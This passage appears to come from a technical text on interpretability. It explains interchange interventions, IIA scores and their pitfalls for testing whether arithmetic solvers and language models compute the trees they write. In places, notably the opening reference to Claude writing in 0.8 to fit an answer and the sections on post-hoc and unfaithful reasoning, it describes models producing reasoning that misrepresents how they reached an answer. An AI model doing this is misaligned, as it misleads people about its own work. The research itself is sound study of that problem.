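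A program would have prevented that trick if Claude had left the cosine to the interpreter instead of writing in 0.8. A program offers less protection in the pen problem, because the numbers in the story are simple enough for a model to try combinations internally until one gives the 26 it already has.

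## How to test whether a solver computes the tree it writes

Probes can suggest where a network represents a product or an operation. To test whether the network uses them as its written tree does, researchers have to change them one at a time and compare the results with what the tree predicts.

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. Their example is a network that adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third. If so, given 4, 5 and 6, it should reach an intermediate sum of 9. If researchers copy the state that supposedly holds this 9 into the network while it is adding 1, 2 and 3, the output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

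If this test succeeds for every pair of inputs, and a similar test succeeds for the state that holds the third number, the calculation is a causal abstraction of the network. By the same definition, an expression tree describes a network's computation if every node has a matching internal state, and changing that state has the same effect as changing the node would.

Geiger and colleagues call the swap an interchange intervention. The input the network is working on is the base, and the input that supplies the new state is the source. The procedure has five steps:

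1. Pick a node of the tree and a location in the network that might carry it.
2. Run the network on the source and save the state at that location.
3. Run the network on the base, but replace its state at that location with the saved one.
4. Make the same replacement in the tree, by hand or with ordinary software.
5. Compare the two results, and repeat with many pairs of problems.

The score is called interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

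$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{Net}(b_i \leftarrow s_i) = \text{Tree}(b_i \leftarrow s_i)\,\big]$$

N is the number of pairs, b is the base, s is the source, and the arrow stands for the swap. The bracket equals 1 if the network and the tree give the same result and 0 otherwise. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of the method, uses this score to measure how closely a simple calculation approximates a network.

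Some swaps shouldn't change the solver's output. If both stories describe a sale, swapping the operation replaces one minus sign with another, so a network unaffected by the swap would still be marked correct. Researchers should therefore also report the score for the pairs where, according to the tree, the swap should change the output.

The test is stricter than measuring accuracy or probing. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that answers every problem correctly but does not always give the predicted answer after a swap. Geiger and colleagues studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They could use probes to read a certain relation between phrases at nearly every location they tried, but swaps showed that only a few of those locations carried the relation in a way that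 affected the output.

### Swapping states in the pen problem

The pen problem is the base. In the source problem, a shop has 5 boxes of 4 pens and gets 7 more, so the tree is (5 × 4) + 7 = 27. If we have found the state that carries the root's operation, copying it from the source into the base should change the base's tree from (3 × 12) − 10 = 26 to (3 × 12) + 10 = 46.

Neither problem has the answer 46, so the network can't have copied it from the source. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for geography. The language model Gemma-2-27B had to name the capital of a given city's country. The researchers copied the output of a small part of the network from a prompt about universities and telephone codes into this one. In more than 40% of cases, the model's top answer became the capital of the country in the other prompt, although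 neither prompt called for that answer.

Other results would also be informative, because with this source each combination of parts gives a different number:

| Result after the swap | What the state probably carried |
|---|---|
| 46 = 36 + 10 | The operation at the root |
| 10 = 20 − 10 | The product, or both of the numbers behind it |
| 29 = 36 − 7 | The last number |
| 43 = 36 + 7 | The operation and the last number |
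| 30 = 20 + 10 | The product and the operation |
| 27 | The whole calculation, or only its answer |
| 26 | Nothing the network needed from that location |

An answer of 43 would mean that the state carries both the operation and an operand, so we should look for a smaller part of that state or an earlier layer. An answer of 26 is harder to interpret, because the network may also store the operation somewhere else.

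Swaps can also distinguish between two trees with the same value. Suppose the network writes (3 × 12) − 10 but computes (12 − 10) + (2 × 12), taking all 10 pens from one box. If the source problem has a shop with 5 boxes of 4 pens that sells 3 pens, this method leaves 4 × 4 = 16 pens in the full boxes. Copying the state for the full boxes into the original problem should then give 2 + 16 = 18. Swapping any node in the written tree would not produce 18, so this result would be evidence that the network used one calculation and wrote another.

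### Four ways to check a price

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, used swaps to choose between rival explanations of a language model's behaviour. They told Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, to say yes only if an item's price was within a certain range, such as $1.30 to $8.55. It was right 85% of the time. The researchers considered four methods it might be using, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

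| Hypothesis | Intermediate step | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 |
| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper one? | 0.86 |
| Mid-point distance | What is the middle of the range? | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | What is the range, as a single item? | 0.72 |

The four methods always give the same answers, so researchers can't tell them apart from answers alone, but a swap should give different results depending on which method Alpaca uses. Suppose the base is a price of $3.50 with the range above, and the source is a price of $2.00 with a range of $4.00 to $9.00. If Alpaca checks the lower limit, swapping in the fact that the source's price is below its limit should change the base's answer from yes to no. If Alpaca compares prices with the mid-point instead, the swap supplies a mid-point of $6.50.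 The base's price is $3.00 away from it, less than half the width of the base's range, so the answer should still be yes.

A network may spread one piece of information over many neurons, so Wu and colleagues trained a search to find the combination of activations that gave each hypothesis its best score. With random combinations, the two boundary hypotheses scored about 0.50 and the other two about 0.60. The trained search scored well above these baselines for the boundary hypotheses, but only slightly above them for the other two.

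The result also held when the task changed. The combinations found for one price range worked equally well for another, scoring 0.95. They still scored 0.83 both when the prompt included irrelevant text and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

For the pen problem, researchers could likewise test (3 × 12) − 10 against the version that opens one box. A high score for the displayed tree would be much stronger evidence if the other version scored close to chance. Wu and colleagues point out that even a perfect score doesn't make a hypothesis the only correct description of a network. A low score doesn't prove a hypothesis wrong either, because the search may have missed the right states.

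### Telling a result from its operands

In the table for the pen problem, a result of 10 could mean that the state carried either the product, 20, or the 5 and the 4 separately. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) found a way to distinguish these possibilities in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They used causal mediation analysis, which treats parts of a network as mediators between the question and the answer. They gave models questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?", copied the output of one component at a time from one question to another, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

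They then ran a control in which both questions had the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping a component that carries only the result should make little difference, while swapping one that carries the operands may still disturb the calculation. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, one group of components in the later layers had accounted for 40.2% of the effect among components of their type, but this share fell to 4.4% in the control, so the group seems to carry the result. The components that move information between words had much the same effect in both versions, which is consistent with them carrying the operands.

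The later components also mattered much less when the model only had to repeat a number from the prompt, in answer to a question about how many of one item Paul has. Their share in that test was 8.7%, so in the sums they did more than output a number.

A control for the pen problem could use 9 boxes of 4 pens, which also makes 36. If the state swapped in from the control holds only the product, the answer should stay at 26. If it holds only the number of boxes, the answer should change to (9 × 12) − 10 = 98.

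Stolfo and colleagues also found strong effects in the first layer, at the numbers. This is expected because swapping the state there is almost the same as changing the number in the question. Similarly, if we swap the first-layer state of the word "sells" for that of "gets", we in effect edit the story. To test the operation, we have to swap a later state, where the network has combined information from several words.

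### What to swap in a tree solver and in a language model

GTS and similar solvers receive placeholders instead of numbers, so researchers can't test them by swapping numeric values. They have to swap parts of the structure instead, namely the operation at each node, its operands, and the sub-goals from which the solver builds the branches. Each swap produces a new tree, so researchers can see directly which parts have changed.

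In both the pen problem and the problem with 5 boxes, the solver multiplies the first two numbers and then uses the third, so a swap that transferred the entire tree would look just like one that transferred only the plus sign. A source that mentions the numbers in another order would be better, such as "7 pens arrive at a shop that has 5 boxes of 4". Its tree multiplies the second and third numbers and adds the first. After the swap, the solver should write (3 × 12) + 10 for the pen problem if the state carries only the plus sign, and (12 × 10) + 3 if it carries the whole tree.

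To test a sub-goal, we could use a problem in which a shop has 8 red pens and 9 blue ones and sells 4, which gives (8 + 9) − 4. Copying the sub-goal of its left branch into the pen problem should produce (3 + 12) − 10, with the minus sign and the 10 unchanged. But the 10 might change too, because GTS derives its right-hand sub-goal partly from the finished left branch. If the 10 changed often, the solver's branches would depend on each other in a way the tree doesn't show.

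Some of these results are unsurprising because GTS is designed to predict each symbol from its node's goal. Replacing the root's goal is therefore likely to change the root's symbol, whatever the goal represents. Swapping encoder states while the network is still processing the story would better test how it arrived at the minus sign.

For a language model, we need to test values as well as structure. Suppose the model writes `boxes * pens_per_box - pens_sold`, and swapping an internal 36 for 20 before it starts writing doesn't change the program. Then the 36 we swapped didn't affect which steps the model chose. If a later swap of the same kind makes the model report 10 although the interpreter returned 26, the model used its own arithmetic for the answer.

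There doesn't seem to be a published interchange test on a tree-generating solver such as GTS. Cheng and colleagues came closest when they swapped the operation between word problems in Llama-3 and got the predicted answers. To find the layers that mattered, they also paired stories with identical numbers but different events, such as buying and eating, so that a swap could transfer only the operation. But the models in these tests gave a number straight away, so the results don't show that a tree written by the same network would match its calculation.

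### Three explanations and what they predict

A language model might write (3 × 12) − 10 because it has followed the events in the story, because it reacts to words such as "sells", or because it already has the answer, 26, and writes an expression that equals it. The table shows which program each explanation predicts in each of four tests.

| Test | Reads the story | Reacts to keywords | Answer first |
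|---|---|---|---|
| Change the story: a shop that sells pens buys 10 more | (3 × 12) + 10 | (3 × 12) − 10 | An expression equal to whatever answer it has reached |
| Replace the numbers with letters | x × y − z | x × y − z | Unreliable, because there is no number to fit |
| Swap in the operation from a story where a shop that sells pens buys 7 more, and hold any early answer fixed | (3 × 12) + 10 | (3 × 12) − 10 | An expression equal to 26 |
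| Swap an early 26 for the 46 from an unrelated problem | (3 × 12) − 10 | (3 × 12) − 10 | An expression equal to 46, such as (3 × 12) + 10 |

Swapping the early answer is the most direct test of whether a program is post-hoc, because it changes only the supposed target and not the story. The table leaves out editing the finished program because all three explanations predict the same result for it.

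A real model may fit different columns on different problems, so researchers would need to count how often each prediction holds across many problems of several kinds.

### Trying the tests on models with a known process

We need some reason to trust a test before we use it to conclude that a solver's program is post-hoc. For example, we can first try the test on models that researchers have built to work in a particular way.

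In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason post hoc. They used three kinds of task, including counting the business days between two dates, and put the correct answer in every prompt. The model learned to write out full reasoning that it didn't need. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same reasoning without giving it the answers.

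Their test for post-hoc reasoning, called necessity, compares the probability of the model's answer with and without the reasoning:

$$\text{Nec} = \frac{\log p - \log p'}{-(\log p + \log p')}$$

Here p is the probability with the reasoning and p′ is the probability without it. The score is 0 if the two are equal, and 0.91 if removing the reasoning lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1. But a fall from 0.99 to 0.90 still gives a score of 0.83, although the model would nearly always give the same answer. A single score can be misleading, so it is better to compare scores between models, as Liu and colleagues did. On all three tasks, the gap between the post-hoc model and the comparison model grew during training, in the direction they expected.

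This case was fairly easy to detect because the researchers left the answer in the prompt when they removed the reasoning, so the model only had to copy it. A network that had computed 26 itself might be harder to detect. The comparison model is also an imperfect standard, because the researchers had to assume that its reasoning was sound. For math solvers, a similar control would be a model trained to write programs for answers given in the prompt. Swapping 26 for 46 inside this model should change its program. If it doesn't, the swap is probably in the wrong place.

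In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small networks on chains such as 3 × 12 − 10 → 36 − 10 → 26, which happen to have the same form as the pen problem, with all results modulo 97. They distinguish stepwise reasoning, where the last number depends only on the written middle step, from skip-step reasoning, where it depends only on the original expression. Both kinds of network produce the same output on the original chain, but if we change the 36 to 50, a stepwise network answers 40 and a skip-step network still answers 26.

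The method a network learned depended on errors the researchers put in the training data. With errors in 1% of the original expressions and 10% of the middle steps, the network reasoned stepwise at first but later skipped the middle step. With the percentages reversed, it kept reasoning stepwise. Networks trained without errors also reasoned stepwise, even though skipping the step would have fitted the data equally well. The researchers think this is because one operation is easier to learn than two. When they made the original expression more complicated, it took more errors in the middle step to make the networks skip it.

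Between the two stages, the first network used both the expression and the step. When they disagreed, it spread its prediction almost evenly over all 97 numbers. A test that only checked whether the answer changed would count this as following the step. Checking for the predicted 40 avoids that mistake. For the same reason, an interchange test on the pen problem should check for 46, not just any answer other than 26.

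These networks are useful for calibrating a test because they can write the same correct steps while using them in opposite ways. But their input is already an expression, so we can't use them to check whether the test detects how a solver turns a story into a tree.

Researchers also need to try the interchange test on a solver that should pass it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a way to train a network so that swapping its internal values has the effects that a chosen calculation predicts. If a solver trained this way on expression trees failed the test, the test would probably be at fault.

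### Searches that can fit any tree

Researchers rarely know in advance which states to swap, so they search for the ones that give the best score. A sufficiently flexible search can find a match even when the network doesn't use the algorithm being tested. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted search can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. One of the assumptions is that the network's activations always retain enough information to identify the input. The search can then read the input from the activations and itself construct whatever state would produce the desired output.

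Sutter and colleagues tested language models on working out which of two people received something. A flexible search reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. When they restricted the search to linear combinations of activations, it came close to 100% only on a fully trained model.

They scored 100% on examples the search hadn't seen, so testing on more problems of the same kind isn't enough. Changing the kind of problem may help. Wu and colleagues also ran their search on a network with random weights, and it scored as high as 69% at some locations. That score fell to zero when they changed the task, although Alpaca's results had held up under the same changes. A convincing test of a math solver should therefore use a simple search, reword the problems after the search is finished, and repeat everything on an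 untrained copy of the solver. It should also include some wrong trees for the search to match, such as 3 × (12 − 10).

### Swaps that create unnatural states

After a swap, one part of the network is in the state it would have for pens arriving and the rest is in the state it would have for pens being sold, a combination that might never occur in ordinary use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such unnatural states with a wide range of methods. In constructed examples, the paper shows that these states can activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, which may then produce the output the researchers expected. A swap could therefore give 46 even if the network normally subtracts in some other way.

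In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how easily this could mislead researchers. They added hidden pathways to four language models, designed not to activate on any of the test prompts, then trained a search to make the models switch between "he" and "she". With the kinds of pathway that are easiest to detect, 81% to 100% of the search's successes depended mainly on the hidden pathways. Measuring how unusual the swapped state looked did little to identify those cases. Forcing later neurons back into their normal ranges and checking how much of the decision disappeared worked better, but this became unreliable when each neuron was within its range and only the combination was unusual.

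These rates are for models that Liu and Chen had deliberately altered. In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammar task, but only when the researchers kept the search away from the states that carried the main signal. The problem may be uncommon in careful tests, but their check could have missed cases in which each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

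### Backup pathways

A network may also have more than one way of reaching the same output, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, lists as a problem with swaps. If we replace the operation at one location and the solver still writes a minus sign, it may have recovered the subtraction from another part of the network that still represents the sale. This is especially likely in a language model, which can use the story again each time it writes a symbol.

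Swapping several locations at once, and repeating the swap at each step as the solver writes the tree, would leave fewer routes for information to bypass the swap. But a larger swap also transfers more of the source problem. If we replaced nearly everything, the solver would write (5 × 4) + 7, and we would learn only that it can solve the source problem.
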